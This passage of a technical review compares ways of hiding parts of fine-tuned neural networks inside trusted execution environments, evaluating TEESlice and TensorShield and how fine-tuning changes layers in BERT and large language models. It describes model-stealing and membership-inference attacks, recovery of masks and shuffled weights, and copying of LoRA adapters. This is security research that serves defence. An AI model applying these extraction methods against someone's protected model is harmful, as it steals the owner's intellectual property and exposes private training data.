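However, the reversal in the averages depends on a single case. For ResNet34 on CIFAR-10, the surrogate scored 86.28% with the last layer hidden and 30.88% with the first four hidden. Without that case, the averages are 4.12 for late shielding and 4.18 for early shielding, which restores the original order. The attack on Magnitude also dropped to 14.31% in this case, so the attacker's training may have failed. A real attacker who got such a poor result would change the settings and try again.

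Zhang and colleagues also used the surrogates to make adversarial images, which contain small changes designed to cause a wrong answer. When only the last layer was hidden, at least 95% of the images they tested also fooled the victim model in each of the 20 cases. When the whole model was shielded, between 4% and 27% did. Hiding only the last layer would therefore give a company almost no protection against this attack. The paper's figures for Serdab on this test are identical to its figures for another measure, presumably because of a copying error, so they can't be used to judge whether shielding the early layers works better.

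### How fair the comparison is

The benchmark doesn't compare equal amounts of early and late shielding, because Serdab hides four early layers and DarkneTZ hides one late layer. Which scheme hides more also depends on the measure. Serdab hides more layers and takes more computation, but the final layer that DarkneTZ hides holds more task-specific information when it has 100 outputs than when it has four outputs. A fairer test would give early and late shielding the same budget of secure memory or computation.

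Testing on CIFAR's tiny pictures may favour early shielding, because public early layers may fit them less well than ordinary photographs, making the victim's early layers harder to replace. If so, a company working with full-size photographs would get even less protection from hiding its first four layers.

The attacker sees only the labels the device returns. If the device returned a score for every class, each answer would reveal more. This would probably help the attacker most against DarkneTZ, because its hidden last layer produces the scores.

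The whole-model baseline may also be unreliable. With a public VGG19 and about 500 labels, the attacker scored 10.9% on CIFAR-10, where guessing would give 10%. Features learned from ImageNet should give higher accuracy than that, so the attacker's training settings may have been poor. A stronger attacker would reduce the protection from even whole-model shielding. If the surrogate could reach 50% on CIFAR-100 with all of ResNet18 hidden, and the other results stayed the same, late shielding would close 36% of the gap instead of 17%, and early shielding would close 11% instead of 5%.

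These doubts would not make either configuration look secure. The surrogates in these tests were already close to the unprotected model, and a better attacker would presumably also do better against partial shielding. But the doubts make small differences between the two configurations hard to interpret, especially as the paper gives one accuracy per case without a margin of error.

### How much of the network must be hidden

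The obvious remedy is to hide more layers. Zhang and colleagues extended the shielded part step by step from each end of the network, repeating the attacks each time, until the surrogate did no better than it did against whole-model shielding. They measured the cost as the share of the network's additions and multiplications that the TEE would have to perform. These are the averages for the 12 main cases:

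| Attack to prevent | Shielding from the output end | Shielding from the input end |
|---|---|---|
| Model stealing | 82% | 95% |
| Membership inference | 17% | 68% |

Stopping model stealing required hiding the entire network in 8 of the 12 cases when hiding started from the output, and in 11 when it started from the input. The exceptions were mostly models trained on UTKFace. With ResNet18, hiding the 37% of the computation nearest the output was enough for UTKFace, but the other three datasets required hiding all of it.

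At these levels, partial shielding loses most of its speed advantage over full shielding. With the slowdown factor of 30 that Zhang and colleagues use here, and ignoring data transfer time between the TEE and the GPU, a network with 82% of its computation in the TEE would take about 25 units of time, compared with 30 for full shielding and 1 for none. If shielding started from the input end, the network would take more than 28.

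The averages would also be a poor guide for a particular company, because the amount of shielding needed varied so much between datasets and networks that Zhang and colleagues saw no way to predict it without running the attacks. The amount also depends on how close to the baseline the company wants to keep the surrogate, a tolerance their method lets it set. A company that would accept a surrogate 10 points better than the baseline might need to hide much less than one that wanted an exact match.

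### Why both ends fail

Zhang and colleagues blame what they call training before partition, in which the company divides the network only after fine-tuning it. By then, private information may have spread through all the layers, so any exposed layer can reveal some of it.

Shielding the early layers fails in a different way from shielding the late ones. An attacker missing the first four layers can use the public model's instead, which are usually similar enough that the private layers above them still work after some retraining. This agrees with the stitching experiments, in which the first half of one image network could often replace the first half of another.

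An attacker who is missing the last layer has no public version of it, because its outputs are the company's own classes. But the exposed layers have already learned to separate those classes, so the attacker only needs to train a new final layer. In the ResNet18 case, with the same number of labels, a surrogate built from the public model alone reached 15% accuracy, while one built from the victim's exposed layers reached 70%. The exposed layers raised accuracy by about 55 points, even without the network's most task-specific layer.

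Yosinski and colleagues found in 2014 that specificity increased over several layers, so their results didn't imply that shielding the last layer would be enough. DarkneTZ's configuration in this benchmark exposes all but one of those layers. The late-layer rule is more plausible if it hides half the network rather than a single layer. Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that even this would usually protect the model less than shielding all of it, though it might still make theft much harder.

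Their evidence only partly supports the diagnosis. It shows that the exposed layers as a group help the attacker, but they did not measure how much private information each layer holds. The eight cases in which they hid layers starting from the output end and had to hide them all imply that even the victim's first layers gave the attacker some advantage over public ones. That fits Neyshabur and colleagues' finding that the first layer of a fine-tuned X-ray network was critical. But these eight results could also reflect a strict tolerance or random variation in a weak baseline.

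Zhang and colleagues may have spread the changes across more layers than usual when they trained the victim models. They started with a learning rate of 0.1, which is high for fine-tuning, and trained for 100 passes through the data. A company that used a lower learning rate would probably leave its early layers closer to the public model's.

Even with these settings, the attacker could undo most of ShadowNet's shuffling by comparing each of the victim's filters (the small groups of weights in a convolutional layer) with all the filters in the same layer of the public model. The closest public filter gave the correct position more than 95% of the time. Fine-tuning had therefore changed most filters by less than they differ from one another, yet the combined changes were very useful to an attacker. This is another reason not to judge a layer's private value by how far its weights have moved.

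If this diagnosis is right, the solution is to choose the exposed weights before training, as eNNclave does. TEESlice, Zhang and colleagues' own design, also does this, but it adds small private parts throughout the public network.

### Why late shielding works better for membership

Hiding late layers was much more effective against membership inference. To match whole-model shielding, the TEE had to perform an average of 17% of the computation when shielding late layers, compared with 68% when shielding from the input end. The late-layer figure was 16% for AlexNet, 24% for ResNet18 and between 3% and 21% for VGG16. Across ResNet34 and VGG19, the averages were 28% for late layers and 76% from the input end. By the same rough estimate as before, a network with 17% of its computation in the TEE would run about five times as fast as one fully inside it.

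A hospital supplier that mainly wants to conceal whose scans it trained on could therefore get good protection by hiding a moderate number of late layers, but this would do little to stop a competitor from copying the model.

However, hiding only the last layer did not reduce Zhang and colleagues' attack to random guessing, which seems to contradict Mo and colleagues' original DarkneTZ tests, where it did. The attack identified membership correctly 70% of the time with no shielding, 67% with the first four layers hidden, 64% with the last layer hidden and 50% with the whole model shielded. Hiding the last layer closed 29% of the gap between no shielding and whole-model shielding, while hiding the first four closed 13%. Hiding the last layer did better in 9 of the 12 cases.

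The difference probably comes from how each attacker handled the missing layer. Mo and colleagues' attacker searched only the exposed layers for signs that an example had been in the training data. Zhang and colleagues' attacker trained a replacement layer on the victim's answers, then used the rebuilt model's confidence in its predictions to guess which images the victim had trained on. A network is often more confident about images it has seen before, and the exposed layers preserved enough of this gap in confidence for the rebuilt model to show it.

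An earlier experiment helps to explain why hiding a few more late layers works. Mo, Shamsabadi and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Characterizing and Limiting Information Exposure in DNN Layers*, trained a small network on half of a dataset, which they treated as private. They then retrained one layer at a time, either on the private half or on all the data, and compared the network's error on the two halves. The risk score for a layer is

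$$R=\frac{\epsilon_{\text{private}}-\epsilon_{\text{all}}}{\epsilon_{\text{private}}}$$

Each $\epsilon$ is the difference in error between the non-private and private halves after retraining the layer on the data named in the subscript. A score of 0.63, for example, means this difference was 63% smaller when the layer learned from all the data than when it learned from the private half alone. A high score indicates the layer can store a lot of information about particular training examples.

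The first layer had the lowest score on all three datasets, and the last convolutional layer had the highest. The last convolutional layer scored 0.63 on both handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, and 0.5 on CIFAR-10. Early layers mostly learn features that many images share, so they reveal less about any one image.

This suggests why shielding late layers affects the two attacks so differently. A thief can use any feature that helps classify new images, and fine-tuning improves such features in many layers. A membership attacker needs traces of individual examples, which are concentrated near the output. When the attacker replaces several late layers and trains them on other images, the model loses most of those traces but keeps the useful features in its remaining layers.

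The benchmark probably overstates how much a typical model leaks. Every victim model in the membership tests classified at least 99.9% of its training images correctly, while accuracy on new images was as low as 48%. A model that has memorized its training data to this extent is easy to attack. Mo and colleagues also attacked networks trained on a reduced version of ImageNet, where accuracy on training images was only 8 to 9 points higher than on new ones. With every layer exposed, the attack's precision was between 54% and 57%, so there was little leakage for shielding to prevent.

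## Two designs that isolate what differs from the public model

If fine-tuning leaves private information in every layer, a company can keep private data away from the weights it plans to expose, or it can fine-tune as usual and then look for the changes an attacker would want. TEESlice, which Zhang and colleagues built after running the benchmark, takes the first approach, and TensorShield takes the second. In both, what to hide depends on how the private model differs from a public one, wherever in the network those differences are.

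### Training after partition

eNNclave also divides a network before training it, but its private weights all sit at the end, where they can only recombine features that the public layers already compute. TEESlice spreads small private parts through the network, so private training can adjust the features along the way. Zhang and colleagues build such a model in four steps:

1. They freeze a public network, the backbone. Between its layers they insert slices, small private layers that each take the output of one backbone layer and feed into another at most two layers further on. A slice is 18 times smaller than the backbone layer it leads to.
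2. They train the slices on private data. The network multiplies each slice's output by a trainable importance value, and training penalizes complexity as well as errors, so slices that contribute little should end up with low values.
3. They delete every slice whose importance value is below 0.05.
4. They compare the accuracy with that of an ordinary fine-tuned victim model. If it is within 1%, they save the network, delete the least important slices that remain and retrain. Otherwise they retrain without deleting anything. After a set number of rounds, they keep the last network they saved.

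Unlike a division made after training, the pruning needs no security test, because deleting slices cannot move private information into the backbone.

On the device, the slices and the backbone's non-linear steps run in the TEE, and the backbone's linear layers run on the GPU. The non-linear steps run in the TEE because they involve little arithmetic and the method that protects data on its way to the GPU works only for linear layers.

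### Masking the data that crosses the boundary

The backbone's weights are public, but an attacker might be able to reconstruct a slice from the features entering and leaving it. *VeilTune* (2026) demonstrates a similar leak in protocols for fine-tuning someone else's hidden model. The owner of the training data was able to copy the private adapter from the intermediate results those protocols reveal.

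TEESlice therefore masks everything it sends to the GPU. Let $h$ be the input to a linear layer $g$, rounded to 8-bit whole numbers. The TEE adds a random mask $r$, keeps the remainder after division by a large prime $p$, and sends the result. When the GPU returns its answer, the TEE subtracts the mask's effect:

$$g(h+r)-g(r)=g(h)\pmod p$$

Suppose the layer multiplies by 5, the input is 3, $p$ is 101 and the mask is 90. The GPU receives 93 and returns the remainder of 465, which is 61. The TEE subtracts the remainder of 5 × 90, which is 46, and gets 15, the correct answer. The 93 carries no information about the input, because every other input would also give 93 with some equally likely mask.

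The TEE can also check that the GPU computed a layer correctly. For a layer with weights $W$, it picks a secret random vector $s$ and computes $Ws$ in advance. The GPU's output multiplied by $s$ should then equal the input multiplied by $Ws$. Checking this takes far less arithmetic than repeating the layer.

The headline results leave out the computation needed to prepare the masks. Computing $g(r)$ takes as much arithmetic as running the layer, so Zhang and colleagues have the company or the TEE do it beforehand. Each mask can be used only once, because if two inputs share a mask, subtracting one message from the other reveals the difference between the inputs. A camera that runs all day would need a constant supply of new masks, and preparing them in the TEE would mean running the backbone there after all.

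Some other systems save this work by storing a few masks and mixing them in random proportions. *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* shows that the mixtures stay within a small, predictable set of directions, which an attacker can identify and remove. The attack recovered the secrets of one layer of a LLaMA-3 8B model in about six minutes. It did not target TEESlice, but mixing stored masks would presumably weaken TEESlice too.

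### How well the slices protect the model

Across the benchmark's 12 main cases, the slices took 4.95% of the computation on average. The surrogate was 1.23 times as accurate as under whole-model shielding, a result that closes about 93% of the accuracy gap between no shielding and whole-model shielding. None of the five earlier schemes closed more than 21% of that gap on average. Membership inference did no better than guessing.

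Zhang and colleagues used a public ResNet18 as the backbone for every victim, so victims that were also ResNet18s give the cleanest comparison. All figures are percentages.

| Dataset | Victim's accuracy | TEESlice model's accuracy | Surrogate, whole model shielded | Surrogate, TEESlice | Computation in slices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 95.47 | 93.65 | 19.88 | 31.40 | 3.80 |
| CIFAR-100 | 79.94 | 76.79 | 15.41 | 10.90 | 5.33 |
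| STL10 | 87.51 | 86.22 | 21.66 | 29.19 | 3.80 |
| UTKFace | 86.97 | 88.24 | 45.41 | 51.95 | 4.58 |

The surrogates sometimes did better against TEESlice than against whole-model shielding, even though the exposed weights are public. This is probably because the attacker trains a differently built network in each case, with few labels and erratic results. Attackers who knew where the slices were averaged 29% accuracy over the 12 cases, no better than the 31% for attackers who knew only the backbone. When Zhang and colleagues varied the number of queries from 50 to 30,000 on CIFAR-100, they found no significant difference between the two defences.

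The stronger argument for TEESlice is how it is built. A fully frozen backbone, like eNNclave's extractor, contains no information from the private data, whereas the exposed part of a model split after training may contain some, as *Amulet* (2025) also warns.

Zhang and colleagues report an average relative accuracy loss of 0.34%, excluding AlexNet, where the better backbone raised accuracy. Gains on some datasets lower that average, but losses on others are larger. The ResNet18 model lost 3.9% of its accuracy on CIFAR-100, and in the 2024 journal version, Li and colleagues report a drop from 81.00% to 76.53% for a ResNet34 victim on the same dataset. Both losses exceed the 1% limit that the pruning is supposed to enforce. A company should expect small losses on easy tasks and possibly several points on a task with many classes.

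The speed-up also depends on the victim model. Zhang and colleagues report that TEESlice is on average 18 times as fast as running the victim inside SGX, but that average includes VGG16 victims, which TEESlice replaces with an inherently faster network. For ResNet18 victims, TEESlice processed 47 to 65 images a second, which is enough for live video and 6 to 8.5 times as fast as the 7.7 images a second inside SGX. With no protection, the rate was 289 images a second.

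The slices took 40% of the running time, moving data between the GPU and the TEE took 36%, the non-linear steps took 21%, and the backbone's GPU work took only 3%. Counting the arithmetic in the slices therefore gives a poor estimate of the delay. Memory could also be a problem on phones. Li and colleagues measured 32 to 64 MB of secure memory in use, which fits in SGX but is at or above the upper end of what TrustZone typically has.

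### The extension to language models

Li and colleagues extended TEESlice to transformers by using LoRA adapters as the slices. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes a large weight matrix and trains two thin matrices beside it. At the smaller model size they used, a 768 by 768 matrix has about 590,000 weights, and its adapter has about 6,100. The importance values were hard to train in transformers, so the pruning step instead deletes the adapters whose weights have the smallest total magnitude.

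Attention needed a different solution, because it multiplies two sets of features that both depend on the input. With masks $r$ and $s$ on the features $q$ and $k$, the GPU would compute

$$(q+r)(k+s)=qk+qs+rk+rs$$

The TEE can prepare only $rs$ in advance. To recover $qk$, it would also have to compute $qs$ and $rk$, each of which takes as much work as computing $qk$. Li and colleagues propose replacing some attention modules with a linear version that masks can protect. The linear version is less accurate, so a trainable value for each module determines which ones to replace.

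Li and colleagues describe the results as covering large language models, but their main experiment uses vision transformers that classify images. The remaining adapters took an average of 0.089% of the computation, with a relative accuracy loss of 0.235%. Much of that saving comes from LoRA, which is small by design. They measured only accuracy and computation in this experiment and did not attack the models.

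TEESlice was tested against a stealing attack on BART, a language model that is small by current standards, using three text classification tasks. The surrogate's accuracy averaged 55.49% against TEESlice, 56.05% against whole-model shielding and 81.46% with no protection. Two of the tasks have only two possible answers, and on those both shielded results were close to 50%, about what guessing would give. So the exposed backbone did not help the attacker, but the attacker was too weak to learn much in either shielded case.

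A stronger attacker can copy adapters without seeing them. In *StolenLoRA*, Wang, Teng and colleagues (2025) attacked vision transformers that had LoRA adapters. They generated pictures from the names of the victim's classes and sent up to 10,000 of them as queries. On the indoor-scene task from the eNNclave tests, the victim scored 85.5% and the copy 82.6%. A copy built on a different public model scored only 65.1%.

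Like eNNclave, TEESlice reveals to the attacker which public model to use. Zhang and colleagues assume that the attacker can identify the public model anyway, so their baseline does not count hiding it as protection. If the attacker cannot, TEESlice reveals more than their tests suggest. 10,000 queries is nearly twice the number of training images for the indoor-scene task and far above the usual 1% cap.

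### Scoring weights against the public model

TEESlice is no help to a company that has already fine-tuned its model and doesn't want to train it again. Sun and colleagues designed TensorShield for this situation. It works with tensors, blocks of weights that are often smaller than a layer, and gives each one a score:

$$I_k=\underbrace{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_i}\,\Delta w_i}_{\text{contribution to training}}\times\underbrace{\big(1-\cos(a_{\text{victim}},a_{\text{public}})\big)}_{\text{difference from the public model}}$$

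Here $w_i$ are the $n$ weights in tensor $k$, $\Delta w_i$ is the latest change to $w_i$, and $L$ is the training loss, a measure of error. The first factor estimates how much the changes to the tensor reduced the loss. Dividing by $n$ stops large tensors from ranking highly just because they have many weights.

The second factor compares two attention maps, $a_{\text{victim}}$ and $a_{\text{public}}$. These are heat maps, produced by Grad-CAM, of the parts of an image that most influence a network's decision at a given tensor. They are unrelated to attention layers in transformers. A tensor's score is zero if the two maps have the same pattern (cosine similarity 1), and it keeps its full score if they do not overlap at all (cosine similarity 0).

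Suppose tensor A contributes 10 to training and its maps have a similarity of 0.95, while tensor B contributes 4 and has a similarity of 0.5. A scores 10 × 0.05 = 0.5 and B scores 4 × 0.5 = 2, so B ranks first for hiding, although A would rank first by contribution alone. The attacker already has a public tensor that apparently does much the same job as A, so hiding A would take up secure memory and achieve little.

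The scores rank the tensors but do not determine how many to hide. To choose the number, Sun and colleagues hide the highest-scoring tensors and simulate the usual stealing attack. Fully training the surrogate would take about 100 passes through the data for each candidate set, so they run at most 20 and track the surrogate's initial loss and how fast it falls. Once both match an attack on a fully shielded model, they try hiding a smaller share of each chosen tensor. They aim to keep the surrogate's accuracy within one percentage point of its accuracy under whole-model shielding.

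### Differences near the input

Sun and colleagues illustrate the method with a ResNet18 fine-tuned on CIFAR-100. The network has an initial convolution followed by four stages. The victim and the public model had similar attention maps at the initial convolution but different ones at the start of the first, second and third stages. Fine-tuning had therefore changed what the network responded to in early layers as well as later ones.

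Hiding about 8% of the weights, spread over early and late tensors, protected this model about as well as hiding all of them. Hiding the last four layers failed, although they hold over 85% of the weights. Choosing tensors by importance alone also protected the model, but it meant hiding five more. TensorShield excluded three of those because the public model had close equivalents and two because they were so large.

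This is good evidence against a rule based on depth, at least for this network.

Across four convolutional networks and four datasets, model stealing against TensorShield was 1.03 times as accurate as against a fully shielded model, and membership inference was no better. On a phone development board, TensorShield was on average 4.3 times as fast as Occlumency, which runs everything in the TEE, and 5.9 times as fast as GroupCover, which disguises every linear layer. The largest speed-ups were 17 times over Occlumency and 25 times over GroupCover. On a Raspberry Pi with no GPU acceleration, the averages fell to 2.1 and 1.7 times.

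The lower ratio of 1.03 does not show that this design is better than TEESlice, whose ratio was 1.23, because the experiments used different networks and training settings. Sun and colleagues' victim models were also less accurate. Their ResNet18 scored 61% on CIFAR-100, compared with 80% for Zhang and colleagues', so there was less to steal. Sun and colleagues did not test TEESlice, saying that it has to be part of training.

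### Where TensorShield could fail

TensorShield chooses which tensors to shield by simulating an attack, and reports results against the same kind of attack. A thief with better training settings, more queries or a different public model might get more from the exposed 92% of the weights. A better attack on TEESlice's exposed weights would gain nothing, because those weights are already public.

Attention maps may also miss important differences, because they only record which parts of an image a network responds to. A public model might use a face to detect a person, while a company's model uses it to tell employees apart. Their maps could be almost identical even though the public tensor would be a poor substitute for the company's. The simulated attack should catch some of these mistakes, because the surrogate would learn too quickly, but the company would then have to hide more tensors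 to make up for the bad ranking.

A more serious weakness may be the data that crosses the boundary. To save time, TensorShield masks only the features that reveal membership. In the CIFAR-100 example it masks none, so the device's owner could record what enters and leaves a shielded tensor. A 3-by-3 convolutional filter over 64 channels has 576 weights, and each position where it is applied gives one equation in those weights. A few images could in principle supply enough equations to solve for the filter. Sun and colleagues' stealing attack used only exposed weights and output labels, so it would not have revealed this weakness.

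For larger images, TensorShield often runs the critical tensors on the GPU in disguised form, and the public model helps the attacker here too. *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* examines schemes that shuffle the columns of a weight matrix, rescale them or add structured noise. Shuffling and rescaling leave each column's direction intact. If a public column is (1, 2) and fine-tuning changes it to (1.1, 2), multiplying it by 3 gives (3.3, 6), which still points almost the same way as (1, 2). An attacker can match such columns to the public model's and then fine-tune the result on a few labeled examples. This produced accurate copies of models protected by three recent schemes, ArrowCloak, TSQP and LoRO. The paper did not test TensorShield, but a company would need to check that its own disguise resists the attack.

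### What each design needs from the public model

TEESlice, like eNNclave, needs a public model whose features suit the private task. A poor match shows up before release, as lower accuracy or more slices to run in the TEE.

TensorShield compares the victim with one public model of the same structure, so it depends on a guess about what attackers have. If attackers cannot get that model, perhaps because its developer has withdrawn it, the second factor discounts weights that would be hard for them to replace, and the company may leave those weights exposed. If attackers have a better public model, some of the secure memory protects weights they could replace anyway.

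Neither design suits a company whose starting model is private. TEESlice would expose that model, the most valuable part, and TensorShield would treat a tensor's similarity to it as a reason not to hide the tensor. *LoREnc* (2026) addresses this case by encrypting parts of the base model along with its adapters and keeping the keys in protected hardware.

### Independent tests and later designs

Most of the evidence on both designs comes from the people who built them. Surveys such as *SoK* (2026) and *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (2026) describe how TEESlice works, but they are not independent attempts to break it. Independent testing matters more for TensorShield, because the case for its security rests on experiments.

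AegisGuard, a newer design by Wang and colleagues, who include one of TEESlice's developers, keeps TEESlice's basic division but shields only some of the private adapters. To choose which ones, the team adds random noise to adapters during training and ranks them by their effect on model stealing. The chosen adapters are then compressed. The attacker's surrogate model reached about 39% accuracy, the same as when everything was shielded. Responses were two to three times as fast as with earlier designs, and the system used a quarter of the secure memory. Because some exposed adapters have learned from private data, AegisGuard lacks TEESlice's guarantee and relies, like TensorShield, on measuring which private weights an attacker can use.

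Other designs keep every adapter hidden. *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX* (2026) describes one called LoRATEE, which runs private adapters in a TEE and the base model's linear layers on an untrusted GPU. The paper's own system runs both the base model and the adapter inside TDX, Intel's TEE for whole virtual machines. It is for cloud servers, where the adapter's owner and the user both distrust the operator. If such hardware is available and fast enough, there is no need to choose which layers to expose.

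## Where fine-tuning changes a pretrained transformer

The main tests of TEESlice and TensorShield used convolutional image networks, which have a different structure from transformers. Fine-tuning can change a transformer mostly near the output or almost evenly across its layers, depending on the training method and the task.

### A running total that every layer adds to

A transformer language model turns each token into a list of numbers and passes it through a stack of blocks, 12 in the smaller version of BERT and 80 in Llama-2-70B. Each block has an attention part, which brings in information from other tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. Researchers usually call the whole block a layer. After the last block, an output layer turns the numbers into predictions, such as a score for every possible next token.

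Because of its skip connections, a block adds to its input instead of replacing it. Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, write this as

$$x^{(\ell+1)}=x^{(\ell)}+f(x^{(\ell)},\theta^{(\ell)})\qquad\text{so that}\qquad x^{(L)}=x^{(0)}+\sum_{\ell=0}^{L-1}f(x^{(\ell)},\theta^{(\ell)})$$

Here $x^{(\ell)}$ is the input to layer $\ell$, $\theta^{(\ell)}$ is that layer's weights, and $f$ is the function the layer computes. The final result is the original input plus everything the layers add. Researchers call this running total the residual stream.

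In a convolutional network, the image usually shrinks from stage to stage while the number of features grows, so a layer fits in only a few positions. A transformer's layers all have the same shape, and their inputs and outputs are the same size, so an attacker who is missing a layer can leave it out and the layers on either side will still connect. A transformer also carries forward what its first layer added, so a late layer can use it. This made the layers of vision transformers look alike in the CKA comparisons. A transformer's architecture therefore does less than a convolutional network's to force a progression from general early layers to specific late ones.

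The order of the layers still matters, because each one learns to work with what the earlier ones have added. In *Investigating Transferability in Pretrained Language Models*, Tamkin, Singh and colleagues (2020) shuffled BERT's layers and then fine-tuned the whole model on 5,000 examples. On average, the shuffled model did little better than one that started from random weights.

### BERT changed most near the output

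During pretraining, BERT learns to fill in missing words and to judge whether one sentence follows another. *What Happens To BERT Embeddings During Fine-tuning?* (Merchant, Rahimtoroghi et al., 2020) fine-tunes the 12-layer version on three tasks: judging whether one sentence implies another, finding the answer to a question in a passage, and identifying the grammatical links between words.

To see what had changed, they measured how similar every pair of 5,000 tokens was at a given layer, first in the original BERT and then in the fine-tuned one. The correlation between the two sets of similarities is 1 if the layer arranges the tokens the same way as before.

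In all three models, the layers near the input changed very little. The sentence-pair model changed least, and its next-to-last layer still scored 0.84. The question-answering model stayed close to the original up to layer 7, then diverged sharply. The grammar model began to diverge at layer 4 or 5. *A Closer Look at How Fine-tuning Changes BERT* (2021) confirmed that the higher layers change more, but found that even these still had a correlation above 0.5 with the originals.

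This comparison does not show which weights changed, since late layers also pass on changes made in earlier ones. Merchant and colleagues also froze the lower layers during fine-tuning, a more direct test of which weights need to change. Accuracy on the sentence-pair task barely fell until they froze the last two layers. Question answering got significantly worse when three or fewer layers could change, and performance on the grammar task fell with even fewer layers frozen. A company with a task like the sentence-pair one could keep about ten of the twelve layers public and shield only the last two, but it would have to shield more for a task like the grammar one.

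The fine-tuned models also differed much more from the original on text from their own task than on Wikipedia sentences. A company that compares its model with the public one on general text could therefore underestimate how much private training has changed it.

### Which layers are hard to do without

Tamkin and colleagues replaced some of BERT's pretrained layers with random weights, fine-tuned the whole model and measured how much its performance dropped. An attacker who cannot download pretrained versions of the shielded layers would be in a similar position, but would have the victim's exposed layers and not just BERT's.

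With 5,000 examples, early layers were generally the most useful, but this varied by task. For judging whether a sentence answers a question, almost all the benefit came from the first four layers. For judging whether a film review is positive, losing the middle layers hurt performance most. For judging whether a sentence is grammatical, the benefit was spread more evenly across layers.

In most cases, the early layers accounted for more of the improvement when there were more examples. Tamkin and colleagues suggest that a large dataset lets the network learn a substitute for the middle and late layers, while a small one leaves it reliant on the pretrained ones. If so, the early layers would be the main obstacle for an attacker with 50,000 labels and no public model, while an attacker with 500 labels would also struggle to replace the later layers.

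Tamkin and colleagues also trained a simple classifier on each frozen layer's output. The classifiers for the first six layers scored close to chance on all three tasks, although those layers' weights were very useful for fine-tuning. A company that chose which layers to hide from this attacker based on these scores would expose some of its most valuable layers.

### Late layers can be specific to the public task

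Fine-tuning changes BERT's late layers most, but some of that change may remove what pretraining put there, which would weaken the case for hiding those layers. In *Revisiting Few-sample BERT Fine-tuning*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2020) gave random weights to up to six of the top layers of the 24-layer BERT, along with a small part that summarizes the sentence for the classifier. They then fine-tuned the whole model as usual.

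Discarding these pretrained weights improved the average result on every dataset under the standard three passes through the data. The largest gain was on the sentence-pair task with 1,000 training examples, where accuracy rose from 52.2% to 66.4%. Longer training reduced the advantage on that task to 1.3 points (68.8% against 67.5%) and removed it on the grammaticality task. The pretrained top layers were therefore a poor starting point, but further training could mostly make up for this.

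Resetting the top layers also reduced how far their weights moved during fine-tuning. Zhang and colleagues conclude that these layers may be too specialized for the pretraining task. If so, the distance a late layer moves from its public version overstates its private content, because part of that movement undoes specialization for filling in missing words.

So a layer can be task-specific without being private, though the late-layer rule treats the two as the same. The top layers of a public BERT are specific to a task that anyone can look up, and anyone can download their weights. As with image networks, an attacker might even do better by discarding those layers than by keeping them.

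### Removing the late layers of decoder models

BERT reads a whole sentence at once. Most current language models are decoders, which predict each token from the ones before it. Gromov and colleagues removed layers from seven public decoder models with 2.7 billion to 70 billion parameters. To choose which ones to remove, they measured the angle between the running total before and after each group of $n$ layers:

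$$d=\frac{1}{\pi}\arccos\left(\frac{x^{(\ell)}\cdot x^{(\ell+n)}}{\lVert x^{(\ell)}\rVert\,\lVert x^{(\ell+n)}\rVert}\right)$$

Suppose the total is (10, 0) and a group of layers adds (0, 1). The result, (10, 1), points in almost the same direction, and $d$ is about 0.03. If the group added (0, 10) instead, $d$ would be 0.25. The group is a better candidate for removal in the first case, because the next layer would receive nearly the same input without it.

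The smallest angles were mostly in the deeper part of each network, but not at the final layer, which made a large change and had to be kept. After removing a group of layers, Gromov and colleagues briefly fine-tuned the model on public web text to repair the join. As they removed more layers, accuracy on multiple-choice questions about general knowledge stayed roughly level, then dropped suddenly to the level of guessing. This happened after they had removed 45% to 55% of the layers in the Llama-2 models, 35% in Mistral-7B, 25% in Phi-2 and about 20% in the Qwen models.

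By contrast, Llama-2-70B got worse at school mathematics and common-sense reasoning as soon as any layers were removed. The error in predicting the next word of ordinary text also rose steadily as more were removed, although the repair kept the increase small. Gromov and colleagues suggest that the shallow layers store much of the knowledge and the deeper ones help with more complicated computation.

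An attacker who deletes the shielded layers doesn't need a public copy of them. Suppose a company pretrained its own decoder and shielded a third of it, just before the final layer. If the model mainly answered factual questions, an attacker might be able to skip the shielded layers and repair the model with further training. The repair used 164 million to 328 million tokens of web text and no answers from the original model, so limiting queries would not prevent it. A company selling a mathematics tutor would get more protection from shielding the same layers.

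These results concern abilities the models acquired in pretraining. If a company fine-tuned Llama-2-70B, the attacker could download the original late layers instead of deleting them. The experiment also does not show which layers the company's own training would change.

The same limit applies to *Layer by Layer* (Skean, Arefin and colleagues, 2025), which tested the output of every layer of several language models on 32 tasks, such as sorting texts into categories. In nearly every task, at least one intermediate layer did better than the final one, by an average of 2% to 16% depending on the model. Skean and colleagues suggest that the last layer can become too specialized for the pretraining task, much as in BERT.

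Skean and colleagues attribute the usefulness of middle layers to next-token training rather than to language or the transformer architecture. On ImageNet, four vision transformers trained in other ways improved all the way to the last layer, while one trained to predict the next patch of an image did best in the middle. However useful the middle layers of a public model are, they are still public.

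### The private part as a difference in weights

If a victim model began as a public one, its weights are the public weights plus a difference. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sparsity Curse*, call this difference a task vector and write it as

$$\delta=\theta_{\text{victim}}-\theta_{\text{public}}$$

For example, if a public weight is 0.500 and the victim's is 0.502, the private part is 0.002. An attacker who replaces a shielded layer with the public version loses only that layer's share of $\delta$.

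Where $\delta$ is large depends first on the kind of fine-tuning. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate example answers, and developers use it to turn a model that only continues text into one that follows instructions. Zhao, Gong and colleagues (2026) studied it layer by layer in *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, using Mistral-7B and OLMo2 models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters.

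Their results resemble those for BERT, but the changes were small. In the largest OLMo2 model, CKA between the original and instruction-tuned versions stayed above 0.98 for the first 56 of 64 layers and fell to about 0.94 at the last. When they fine-tuned the 13-billion-parameter model on another dataset, the attention weights moved about 0.05 in the early layers and just over 0.10 in the final one. This gradual increase is far from a clean division between public and private layers.

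That measurement left out the feed-forward weights. *Weight Patching* (2026) compared three Llama models of 3 billion to 13 billion parameters with their instruction-tuned versions and found that the feed-forward weights had changed substantially more than the attention weights. A company that ranked its layers only by how much their attention weights changed would miss the larger part of the difference.

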